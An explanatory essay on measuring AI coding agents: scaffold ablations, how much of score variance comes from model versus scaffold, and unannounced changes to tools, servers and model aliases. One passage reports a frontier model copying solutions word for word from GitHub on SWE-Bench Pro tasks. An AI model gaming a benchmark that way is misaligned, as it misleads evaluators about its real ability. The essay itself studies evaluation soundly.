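Researchers usually find out which part of a system matters through an ablation, in which they add or remove one part at a time. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a widely cited ablation of a coding scaffold. The researchers started with a scaffold that had only a tool for running shell commands and let AI agents improve it over ten rounds, using GPT-5.4 throughout. The score on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 69.7% to 77.0%.

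The researchers then put four parts of the improved scaffold, one at a time, into the original scaffold. The memory was a set of 12 written lessons about problems such as leaving too little margin on speed requirements. The new shell tool displayed hints from files near each command. The middleware, code that runs between the model and its tools, forced a final check before the agent could finish. The system prompt contained 79 lines of general working rules.

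| Scaffold | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% | |
| With the new memory only | 75.3% | +5.6 |
| With the new tools only | 73.0% | +3.3 |
| With the new middleware only | 71.9% | +2.2 |
| With the new system prompt only | 67.4% | −2.3 |
| With all the improvements | 77.0% | +7.3 |

Lin and colleagues point out that the three positive changes add up to 11.1 points, well above the full version's gain of 7.3 points. But the full version also includes the new system prompt, which lowered the score by 2.3 points. Including that effect reduces the sum to 8.8 points and the gap to 1.5 points, or little more than one task.

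As with a model and a prompt, the gains from two parts can overlap, or one part can depend on another. Lin and colleagues say that the rules in the new system prompt depend on the other three parts, so the 2.3-point loss when the prompt was used without them does not show that removing the prompt from the full version would help. Parts can also interfere with each other. The memory, middleware and system prompt all encouraged the agent to check its work again, and the repeated checks used up turns. On the 30 hard tasks, the memory alone scored 63.3% and the full version scored 53.3%.

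The ablation measured each part only as the first change to the original scaffold. Averaging over every possible order of the four parts would require testing all 16 combinations, and the ablation tested six.

Removing one part at a time from a finished scaffold can also be misleading. When Liu and Han took away Claude Code's file-editing tools, Opus 5 solved 36 and 37 of the 45 hard tasks, about as many as before, because it could edit files through the shell. When they took away the shell but left the editing tools, it solved 34. Each part looks almost worthless when removed alone because the other can replace it, but the model could not edit files without at least one of them.

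Noise is a more basic problem for the ablation by Lin and colleagues. The scores of the original and full versions correspond to half tasks, so they average at least two runs. Each single-part score matches a whole number of tasks at every level of difficulty, which suggests only one run. If identical runs disagreed on 12.3% of these tasks, as in the Qwen Code study, the score from one run on the 89 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, and each single-part change would have a standard error of about 3.2 points. None of the four changes would be statistically significant, not even the 5.6-point gain from memory. Detecting a 3-point change reliably would take about 12 runs of each version.

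The 7.3-point gain may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best of ten rounds using the same 89 tasks. The improved scaffold raised the score by 2.3 to 10.1 points in all five tests with other models or reasoning settings, so it probably helps on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, however, it scored 75.6%, compared with 75.2% for the original. Much of the gain may therefore apply only to tasks like those the scaffold was developed on.

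Ben Sghaier and colleagues looked for the important parts differently, by checking whether scores rose or fell after changes to each part of Qwen Code's software. Changes that mostly added code to the part that communicates with the model tended to precede lower scores. However, the correlation was only −0.336, and it weakened to −0.221 after they adjusted for the total size of each release. Because releases usually change several parts at once, this method is reasonable for choosing what to test next, but not for identifying a cause.

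Tests by Fan and colleagues suggest that the most important part of the scaffold also depends on the model. A tool for keeping a written plan helped weaker models continue long enough to attempt a repair. It had little effect on stronger models' accuracy but reduced their costs by cutting unnecessary checks after an edit. Ready-made tools for reading and editing files helped models that were poor at using the shell, while models that were good at it worked well without them.

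*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) cites the ablation by Lin and colleagues as evidence that tools, middleware and memory produce the improvement, while the system prompt alone does not. Apart from the noise, this conclusion depends on what counts as a prompt. Memory, which gave the largest single gain, is also text that the model reads, so an evaluator who counts all such text as part of the prompt would credit that gain to the prompt.

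The boundary between prompt and scaffold can also move between releases. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of eight coding tools from April and July 2026 and found that rules about the agent's behaviour were moving out of the prompt and into configuration. Suppose January's prompt tells the model to run the tests before finishing, and June's scaffold enforces this in code instead. Running January's prompt in June's scaffold applies the rule twice, while running June's prompt in January's scaffold leaves it out. Neither score isolates the rule's effect, so the evaluator has to move the rule with the rest of its release or test it separately.

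## Running several models in several scaffolds

Testing one model in many releases of a scaffold shows how those releases affected that model's scores, but not whether another model would have gained as much. Finding that out requires a crossed design, in which every model runs in every scaffold on the same tasks. The earlier two-by-two table of models and prompts is the smallest example. A larger grid contains too many differences to list individually, so researchers usually summarise it by how much of the variation in scores is associated with the model, the scaffold, and the particular pairing of the two.

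### Splitting up a grid of scores

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold sends the model the full history and never retries a failed tool request. The improved scaffold shortens the history, offers fewer tools and retries failures. The full scaffold also checks the model's work at every step, checks for repeated actions and can return to an earlier state. Each score is the average of two runs.

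| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GLM-5.1** | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| **GPT-5.4** | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| **Kimi K2.6** | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| **Average** | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

We can write the score of model $m$ in scaffold $s$ as a sum of four numbers:

$$S_{ms} = \bar{S} + a_m + b_s + c_{ms}.$$

Here $\bar{S}$ is the average of the whole grid, $a_m$ is the model's average minus $\bar{S}$, $b_s$ is the scaffold's average minus $\bar{S}$, and $c_{ms}$ is the remainder, which is specific to that pair of model and scaffold. For GPT-5.4 in the minimal scaffold, the sum is 58.1 + 0.9 − 4.9 + 0.9 = 55.0.

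The variance of each part is the average of its squared values over the grid. It is 0.56 for the model, 16.67 for the scaffold and 1.81 for the pair, which add up to the total variance of 19.04. By this recalculation from the published scores, the model accounts for about 3% of the variance, the scaffold for 88% and the pair for 9%. The pair's share also includes any noise that the two runs did not average out.

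### The argument that scaffolds matter more

Zhang and colleagues ran the grid to support what they call the Binding Constraint Thesis. It holds that when frontier models of comparable ability work on long tasks, changing the scaffold often affects scores as much as changing the model does, and may affect them far more. The model's only input is what the scaffold sends, including any record of earlier steps and any feedback on mistakes. They argue that a better model makes fewer mistakes but still depends on the scaffold to recover from them. This seems too strong, since a good model with shell access can run the tests and find its own mistakes even if the scaffold doesn't force it to.

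The thesis comes with a test. It would be wrong if an experiment on long tasks varied both the model and the scaffold and found more variance between comparable models than between scaffolds.

Public leaderboard results show that changing the scaffold can affect a score more than switching between leading models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks than SWE-bench Verified, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in one standard scaffold. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 55.4% in Claude Code, a gain of 9.5 points, which is about twice the gap between the best and worst of the six. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in SWE-agent, a scaffold made for coding, and 34% in a general-purpose one.

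Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such evidence is observational, because different teams built the scaffolds with different budgets. The entries may also differ in ways largely unrelated to scaffold design. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired that benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* and found that a frontier model had copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks. On the original benchmark, a scaffold with web access could therefore gain many points without helping the model to program.

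The controlled grid avoids these problems. Its main result is that the full scaffold beat the minimal one by 10 points on average, far more than noise could explain. But the researchers chose three models within one point of each other on a public coding leaderboard, and designed three scaffolds to differ as much as possible in how they handle history and errors. These choices made it likely that the model would account for only a small share of the variation in scores.

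The grid also contains six of nine possible reversals, in which one model beats another in one scaffold and loses to it in a second. These are harder to interpret because the noise level is unclear. In all nine cells, the totals of the two runs differ by at most one task. At the rate of disagreement in the Qwen Code study, the totals of two runs of the same configuration on 100 tasks would typically differ by three or four. Nine matches this close would be very unlikely by luck, so either these configurations were unusually repeatable or the two runs were not fully independent. If the noise really is this low, the reversals are real, but at the usual level most of them could be luck, because most involve gaps of 3 points or less.

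### What two leaderboards show

*Model or Scaffold?* reaches nearly the opposite result with much more data. The study uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test taker together. Here the questions are tasks and the test takers are the runs that companies and researchers submitted to a leaderboard. If $p$ is the chance that a run solves task $i$, then

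$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \mu_m + \gamma_s + \delta_{ms} - b_i,$$

where $\mu_m$ is the contribution of the model, $\gamma_s$ that of the scaffold, $\delta_{ms}$ that of the pair, and $b_i$ the difficulty of the task. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, measured in units called logits. The study estimates the variance of the first three terms and reports each as a share of their total.

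On 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, the model accounts for 53% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 38% and the particular pairing of the two for 9%. This split is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold and 39 of the 65 scaffolds ran only one model. If a company enters its own scaffold once, with a model nobody else has used, and does much better than average, the data can't show whether the model or the scaffold was responsible. The method then divides the advantage 53:38:9, the ratio it estimated for the whole leaderboard.

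The study therefore repeated the analysis on the connected core, the part of the leaderboard where each model ran in at least two scaffolds and each scaffold ran at least two models. To find it, an analyst removes every run whose model appears in only one scaffold or whose scaffold ran only one model. Each removal can leave another model with a single scaffold, so the analyst repeats the process until there are no more runs to remove. This left 35 runs, covering ten models and ten scaffolds. In the core, the model's share is 81%, the scaffold's 14% and the pair's 5%.

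These shares are very uncertain because there are so few models and scaffolds. The 95% interval is 54% to 93% for the model and 2% to 39% for the scaffold. The scaffold's interval includes the 38% from the full leaderboard.

The core also contains a different mix of systems. Its scaffold variance is only slightly lower than the full leaderboard's (0.85 compared with 1.19), but its model variance is three times as high (5.11 compared with 1.66). If the model variance had stayed at 1.66, the shares in the core would have been about 59% for the model, 30% for the scaffold and 11% for the remainder. The total variance is also twice as high, which suggests that the core happens to contain models that are further apart. The model's higher share is therefore probably not just the result of a better method.

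Terminal-Bench 2.0 provides stronger evidence, because 29 of its 55 models appear in more than one scaffold and most runs included five attempts at each task. Across 143 runs, the model accounts for 88% of the variance, the scaffold for 8% and the particular pairing of the two for 4%. The intervals are much narrower, at 82% to 93% for the model and 4% to 14% for the scaffold.

The 8% share makes the effect of scaffolds look smaller than it is, because variance is measured in squared units. The standard deviation is about 1.55 logits for models and 0.47 for scaffolds, a ratio of about three to one. On a task that an average configuration solves half the time, a model one standard deviation better than average would raise the chance of success to about 82%. A scaffold one standard deviation better would raise it to about 62%, which is still a large improvement.

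### Scaffolds that people actually use

Leaderboard entries come from teams that chose their own models and scaffolds. Three studies from July and October 2026 instead ran the same models in several widely used scaffolds under similar conditions. All three found that the scaffold often changed the cost more than the success rate.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 command-line tasks. With the same model, success rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference was of borderline statistical significance. With one model, token use per solved task differed by a factor of 40, from about 28,000 in Goose to 1.1 million in OpenCode.

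That factor is probably too high. Goose's total averages about 750 tokens per turn, less than most scaffolds' system prompt and tool descriptions alone. Each scaffold reports its own token counts, and Goose's may leave out some of the resent text. The other two scaffolds report tokens the same way as each other, and their counts differed by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8.

Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a shell. They also reran every model unchanged in at least one scaffold to measure noise. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds typically changed the result of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same configuration did. Switching models changed the result of 26% of tasks.

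The comparison on the other 445 scorable tasks used four models. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. However, with Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds, apparently because it did not ask the model to continue when a long reply was cut off. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent over two runs.

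Costs also depended on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per attempt as OpenCode, with no detectable improvement. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the same tasks, the three scaffolds' costs were within 10% of each other. Claude Code's opening text is about 16,600 tokens and mini-SWE-agent's about 800, but the smaller scaffold is not always cheaper. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and the growing history made mini-SWE-agent use the most tokens.

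Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi, on the 642 tasks of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro. GLM-5.3's scores varied by at most one point across scaffolds and Kimi K3's by at most two, but Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi. The weakest model, Inkling, scored 91.6% in OpenCode, 89.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 84.1% in Pi. The two stronger models solved about 96% to 98% of the tasks, so their scores had little room to improve with a better scaffold. The differences between scaffolds might have been larger on harder tasks.

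### Why the shares disagree

The table collects the shares from these studies. The first row and the last three were recalculated from published scores or variances, and the pair's share in them includes some run-to-run noise. The leaderboard rows measure ability in logits, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the study compared | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 similar models, 3 deliberately different scaffolds | 3% | 88% | 9% |
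| All SWE-bench Verified runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, connected core | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| All Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| 3 open-weight models, 3 public scaffolds, 642 tasks | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| 7 models, 3 public scaffolds, 45 hard tasks | 96% | under 1% | 4% |
| The same, without the weakest and strongest model | 67% | 4% | 29% |

The shares depend mainly on how different the chosen models and scaffolds are from each other. The last two rows come from the same experiment by Liu and Han. Dropping Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Opus 5.5 reduces the model's share from 96% to 67%, with the same scaffolds and no new runs. The model's share will tend to be large on leaderboards that list several years of models and small in a comparison of this month's best models.

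The choice of scaffolds matters in the same way. Liu and Han cite *Claw-SWE-bench*, by Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in which the scores of five scaffolds running the same model spanned 27.4 points. One of those scaffolds scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. An evaluator who included the minimally connected version would conclude that scaffolds have a very large effect.

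This makes the test proposed by Zhang and colleagues hard to apply. In Dan and colleagues' grid, the average variance is 16.8 between models in the same scaffold and 3.7 between scaffolds with the same model. That would count against the thesis if the three models were comparable, but Inkling is clearly weaker than the other two. Without it, the variances are 0.5 and 0.4, both small enough to be noise. Zhang and colleagues admit that they define comparable models only informally, so a defender of the thesis can always object that the models in an unfavourable result were too far apart.

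The thesis is convincing when one scaffold lacks something important, such as a way to recover from errors or to shorten a long history. For the mature scaffolds that most developers use, the controlled comparisons of 2026 are mostly evidence against it. The choice among these scaffolds usually changes success rates by a few percentage points at most, with large exceptions for particular pairs.

### A share of variance is not a share of a gain

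A small leaderboard with four models and two scaffolds shows why it is wrong to conclude from the 88% in Terminal-Bench 2.0 that 88% of a coding tool's improvement came from its new model.

| | Scaffold A | Scaffold B |
|---|---|---|
| **Model 1** | 10 | 19 |
| **Model 2** | 40 | 49 |
| **Model 3** | 43 | 52 |
| **Model 4** | 67 | 76 |

Scaffold B adds 9 points to every model, so model and scaffold don't interact. The variance between models is 409.5 and the variance between scaffolds is 20.25, so the model accounts for 95% of the total.

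Suppose a tool used model 2 in scaffold A in January and model 3 in scaffold B in June, and its score rose from 40 to 52. The new model contributed 3 of those 12 points and the new scaffold 9, regardless of which was introduced first. The model change therefore accounts for 25% of the gain, although differences between models account for 95% of the variance. Most of that variance comes from models 1 and 4, which the tool never used.

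Removing those two models doesn't solve the problem. With only models 2 and 3 in the table, the model accounts for 10% of the variance and the scaffold for 90%, but their shares of the gain are still 25% and 75%. The variance shares exaggerate the larger effect because variance squares each difference. An evaluator who wants to divide a tool's gain needs to run its old and new models in both its old and new scaffolds, as in the two-by-two design. A leaderboard's variance shares can at best suggest which part to examine first.

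### Whether the effects simply add up

If each scaffold helped every model equally, model and scaffold effects would be additive, and an evaluator could measure them separately and add the results. Two studies of the same leaderboard appear to disagree about whether the effects are additive.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, treat a configuration's ability as the sum of the model's ability and the scaffold's, with no term for interaction between the two. On SWE-bench Verified, the resulting predictions ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 93.0% of the time for configurations whose model and scaffold had appeared in the method's data separately but never together. The figure was 94.9% for a version given all the results.

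This shows that addition predicts well, but it is weak evidence that addition is the right rule. When Ge and colleagues replaced the sum with the larger or the smaller of the two abilities, accuracy on another test fell only from 93.9% to 93.7%. Most of the accuracy probably comes from the estimates of task difficulty. Also, 46 of their 72 scaffolds appear only once, so the data provide little check on the abilities the method assigns to them.

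In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated the interaction between model and scaffold for nine sets of four SWE-bench Verified results. In each set, two models had each run in the same two scaffolds. Six of the nine interactions were statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. In one set, a scaffold from the software company EPAM scored higher than the Agentless scaffold when both ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet but lower when both ran GPT-4o, an interaction of about 15 points.

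Those tests account for the choice of tasks but not for differences between runs or between versions of a scaffold. EPAM's scaffold appears three times with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solving 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks, and Liu and colleagues averaged the three results. The highest and lowest results differ by 116 tasks even though the entries have the same labels. That gap is larger than the interaction of about 76 tasks, so some of the apparent interaction could come from changes to the scaffold.

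The same paper reports that an additive formula explains 98.9% of the variance in the core of the leaderboard. This is weaker support for the other side than it sounds, because the core has only 20 scores and the formula has 16 adjustable numbers. Such a formula would be expected to explain about 79% of the variance even in random scores.

*Model or Scaffold?* largely reconciles the two findings. On both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, leaving out the pair term makes the fit clearly worse, so model and scaffold effects are not strictly additive. But the pair term accounts for only 4% to 5% of the variance in the connected cores, and adding the separate model and scaffold effects predicts scores for untested pairs with an average error of 4 to 7 points.

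Errors of that size matter little when an evaluator compares a very old model with a new one, but a great deal when comparing successive versions of a coding tool, which may differ by only a few points. A typical pair effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0 would move a task from a 50% chance of success to about 58%, although some of that shift is noise or unrecorded differences between runs. Addition is therefore good enough for a rough forecast, but not for deciding whether a 3-point gain came from the model.

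### Can anyone score a model by itself?

Some researchers go further and argue that only a model and scaffold together can have a score. Vats and Golev recommend comparing model-scaffold pairs, and Guo and colleagues describe performance as a property of the pair.

The best argument for this view is that developers increasingly train models and scaffolds together. A model trained with one set of tools may do badly with another, and its score in an unfamiliar scaffold is then a poor measure of what it can do. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) in which models trained on the records of one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in a different one. Models without that training varied far less. Ge and colleagues, whose method depends on separating the model from the scaffold, warn that the method may stop working as more models train with specialised scaffolds.

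So far, the major commercial models show little of this home advantage. In Liu and Han's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks in Anthropic's own Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On 391 easier tasks, Claude Code was about 2 points ahead, but the difference was not significant after correction. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the hard tasks in DeepSeek's own scaffold and between 19 and 23 in the three outside scaffolds.

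Zhang and colleagues accept that buyers should judge the model and scaffold together, but reply that anyone comparing models has to isolate the model's contribution. That seems right. Each score reflects both the model and the scaffold, but when two models run in the same scaffold, the difference between their scores comes from the model. As with a fixed base prompt, the size of that difference depends on what the evaluator kept constant, so the evaluator should name the scaffold whenever reporting the difference.

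### A reference scaffold

Testing every model in every scaffold soon becomes expensive. Ten models in five scaffolds make 50 configurations, before any repeated runs. A common compromise is to run every new model in one reference scaffold, usually a simple one, and keep that scaffold unchanged between waves.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) ran ten models in version 2.4.6 of mini-SWE-agent on 280 chains of 20 programming requests, where each request builds on the code left by the one before. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 39.2% of the chains, Opus 5 completed 61.6%, and Opus 5.5 completed 66.7%. All three used the same scaffold release, so a change of scaffold can't explain the 22-point rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. The 5-point rise to Opus 5.5 is less certain, since each score has a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 6 points either way.

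There is good evidence that a simple reference scaffold ranks models sensibly. *Model or Scaffold?* estimated the ability of 25 models from their Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs in other scaffolds, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the models' results in Terminus 2, the benchmark's reference scaffold. But because the models vary so widely in ability, even a correlation this high leaves a typical error of about half a logit, which could easily change the order of two similar models.

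A simple scaffold can also favor some models over others. Because mini-SWE-agent never shortens the history, a long attempt can overflow the context window. With Qwen3.8-27B, this ended 11 of 45 attempts on the hardest tasks in one run, compared with at most one in the other two scaffolds. The model failed most of those tasks in the other scaffolds too, so the overflows probably lowered its score only slightly. Still, as in Lewis's experiment, a larger context window could help a new model more in mini-SWE-agent than in a scaffold that shortens the history. The version that Dan and colleagues used also stops any command after 30 seconds, which could lower the score of a model that tends to run long test suites.

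The reference scaffold works best alongside the tool's own scaffold, which customers use. If a new model gains 6 points in both, the evaluator can be fairly confident that the model has improved. If it gains 6 points in the tool's own scaffold but none in the reference scaffold, the improvement may depend on that pairing, or the reference scaffold may be limiting the new model's performance. Running one or two more models in both scaffolds would help distinguish these explanations.

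An evaluator can also choose a few reference models and run them in every new scaffold release, as *Model or Scaffold?* recommends. With ten models and five scaffolds, running every model in one reference scaffold and one reference model in every scaffold takes 14 configurations instead of 50. This design estimates both kinds of effect but can't detect interactions between model and scaffold, so the evaluator should use some of the saved runs to test the pairs that customers use.

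## Changes the evaluator did not make

An evaluator can run the same command in January and June, with the same stored prompt and settings file, and still test two different configurations. The tool may have updated itself, or its maker may have changed the default for a setting the evaluator left unset. The company serving the model may also have changed the model or its servers while keeping the model's name the same.

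### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or repaired | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
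| Fault that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| New system prompt instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort to medium because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the tool seemed to have frozen. A message in the tool explained the change, and most users kept the new default. Internal tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results. Anthropic accepted this loss at first, but reversed the decision after complaints.

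The second change was meant to save money. When a user returns to a session after more than an hour, the servers no longer have the processed conversation in temporary storage and have to process it all again. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained that, for a conversation of 900,000 tokens, this could use up a significant part of the user's allowance (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic therefore had the tool delete older reasoning once, when such a session resumed. A bug made it do this on every later turn as well, so the model gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices.

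This fault got past code reviews and several kinds of automated test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. A coding benchmark would probably have missed it too, since attempts rarely pause that long.

The third change told the model to write at most 25 words between tool requests and usually at most 100 in its final reply. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, and several weeks of testing had found no harm. After the complaints, its engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't report the number of runs or the noise, so it is hard to tell how precise that figure is.

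An evaluator who tested Claude Code in January and June would have seen none of these problems, because Anthropic had fixed them all by 20 April. If the evaluator had also tested on 1 April, they would have caught the lower effort setting and possibly the deletion fault. They might then have reported that the model got worse in spring and improved sharply by June, even though much of the decline and the improvement came from the scaffold and its settings.

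A test in Claude Code on 17 April might have understated Opus 4.7's performance, because Anthropic released the model and the brevity instruction on the same day. The repairs also did not restore the old defaults for everyone. Opus 4.6 had started at high effort in February, but from April Opus 4.7 ran at an even higher level by default. An evaluator who never set the effort level would have credited the new model with any benefit from the extra reasoning.

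Setting the effort explicitly and keeping the same release of Claude Code would have prevented most of this confusion. Reading the public changelog helps less, because it can't list bugs that nobody has noticed. Anthropic had answered earlier complaints by pointing to that changelog, according to Fortune (2026).

### When the fault is in the servers

The April 2026 account says that Anthropic's API, the service through which other software sends requests to the model, was unaffected. An evaluator running the same models in a separate scaffold would therefore have avoided all three problems. That would not have helped in August 2025, when faults in Anthropic's servers degraded the models' replies even though the models, prompts and scaffolds were the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults:

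- From 5 August, the system sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. This affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- From 25 August, a configuration error sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious syntax errors into code.
- From about the same date, a software fault sometimes removed the most likely next token from consideration. Anthropic confirmed this for Haiku 3.5 and suspected it for two other models.

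Anthropic's own evaluations missed the faults, partly because they were noisy and partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also had no continuous quality tests on the servers that customers used, and it promised to introduce them.

The first fault shows why averages can hide such problems. After the system sent one request to the wrong server, it tended to send the rest of the conversation there. Suppose the tool normally solves 40% of tasks but only 20% on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of attempts are affected, its score falls by 0.16 points, too little for any ordinary benchmark to detect. If 16% are affected, it falls by 3.2 points, about half the model effect in the invented example.

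The result also depended on where the evaluator bought access. The same fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% through Google's. Timing could also matter. Willison (2025) notes that a fault affecting Opus 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours, long enough to spoil a two-day evaluation.

### One name, several models

The name an evaluator requests may refer to different models over time. Many companies offer an alias, a general name that points to whichever version they currently recommend. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that DeepSeek's alias `deepseek-chat` had pointed to ten successive releases in 19 months. At that rate, the model behind the alias would change two or three times between an evaluation in January and one in June.

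All nine model companies in the study offered dated or otherwise versioned names as well, but only two published a list showing which version each alias currently referred to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the company was serving the version it had evaluated. Replicate, which hosts models made by other companies, came closest. It labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so an evaluator can request the same version later.

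There is less evidence that companies change models under dated names. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran the same experiment on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. Its main measure averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper concludes that only an unannounced update could plausibly explain this. But this is a single case, and the zeros might also come from a fault in the experiment's software, such as a failure to read the model's replies.

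*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) offers weaker evidence. Code that Sonnet 4 wrote for a database passed every test one day and failed one the next, which the paper interprets as a sign of silent changes to the servers. Ordinary variation between runs could easily explain the difference.

### Did GPT-4 get worse at programming?

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) made the best-known claim that a model had declined. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. These were separate dated versions, but people who used GPT-4 under its general name could move from one to the other without changing anything themselves.

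One test used 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The researchers sent each reply straight to the site's automatic judge. The share that passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

The June version had started putting three backticks before and after its code, a common way to mark code for display. The judge treated the backticks as part of the program, so correct answers failed. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) and argued that the study had found a change in the model's behaviour, not a loss of capability. When Chen and colleagues removed the text around the code, GPT-4's score rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. Fifty problems may be too few to establish that improvement, but the corrected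 scores no longer showed the reported collapse in programming ability.

The change still mattered to anyone whose software ran GPT-4's replies directly, and the prompt had asked for code only.

In another test from the same study, the measured decline depended heavily on the prompt. The test asked GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell by 33 points between the two versions when the prompt requested step-by-step reasoning, but by only 9 points without that request. The difference arose because the June version usually answered immediately despite the request.

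### A 6.5-point gap between two studies

*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* gives a more recent warning about comparing new results with old ones. Rudyk and colleagues compared prompts across models and also repeated part of a 2025 study by Khojah and colleagues. Both studies gave GPT-4o the same three kinds of prompt at the same temperature, and the table covers the same 195 tasks.

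| Prompt | Khojah and colleagues | Rudyk and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 47.7% | 42.3% | −5.4 |
| Few-shot | 51.6% | 43.6% | −8.0 |
| Chain-of-thought | 47.2% | 41.0% | −6.2 |

The average difference is 6.5 points, or about 13 tasks. That is too large to be run-to-run noise, since the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 0.6 points.

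The paper mentions two reasons for its lower overall scores: it used a different Mistral model and omitted a successful prompting technique. Neither can explain a gap in scores for the same model with the same prompts.

The two studies may have used different versions of GPT-4o, because the newer study doesn't give a dated version. It also reached the model through OpenRouter, which passes requests to model providers. Rudyk and colleagues added a 1,024-token limit on replies, but this probably had little effect, because they excluded tasks where a cut-off reply left no usable code. The studies may also have extracted or tested the code differently. Regrading the older study's stored answers with the newer study's software would show whether the gap came from the answers or the grading.

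In the new study, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 41.9% with the zero-shot prompt, only about half a point below GPT-4o. An evaluator who used the older study's published GPT-4o score of 47.7% instead of rerunning the model would have greatly overestimated the gain from upgrading, putting it at almost 6 points.

### Fixing the version

The easiest precaution is to request a dated model version instead of an alias. This stops the company from switching the evaluator to a new model, but it doesn't prevent server faults like those of August 2025. It also doesn't keep the scaffold constant, so the evaluator has to choose a particular scaffold release and turn off automatic updates.

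If anyone can download a model's weights (its trained numbers), the evaluator can go further and run the model on a private server. Ben Sghaier and colleagues did this in their study of Qwen Code releases. The evaluator also needs to keep the server software and numerical precision the same, because a change in either can affect the output. The main drawback is that many leading models cannot be downloaded.

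Renting access to an open model does not give the same protection. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular company, monitored for more than four months. Of these changes, 34 were to open-weight models. Different hosts may also run the same open model at different precision. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI published the precision it used.

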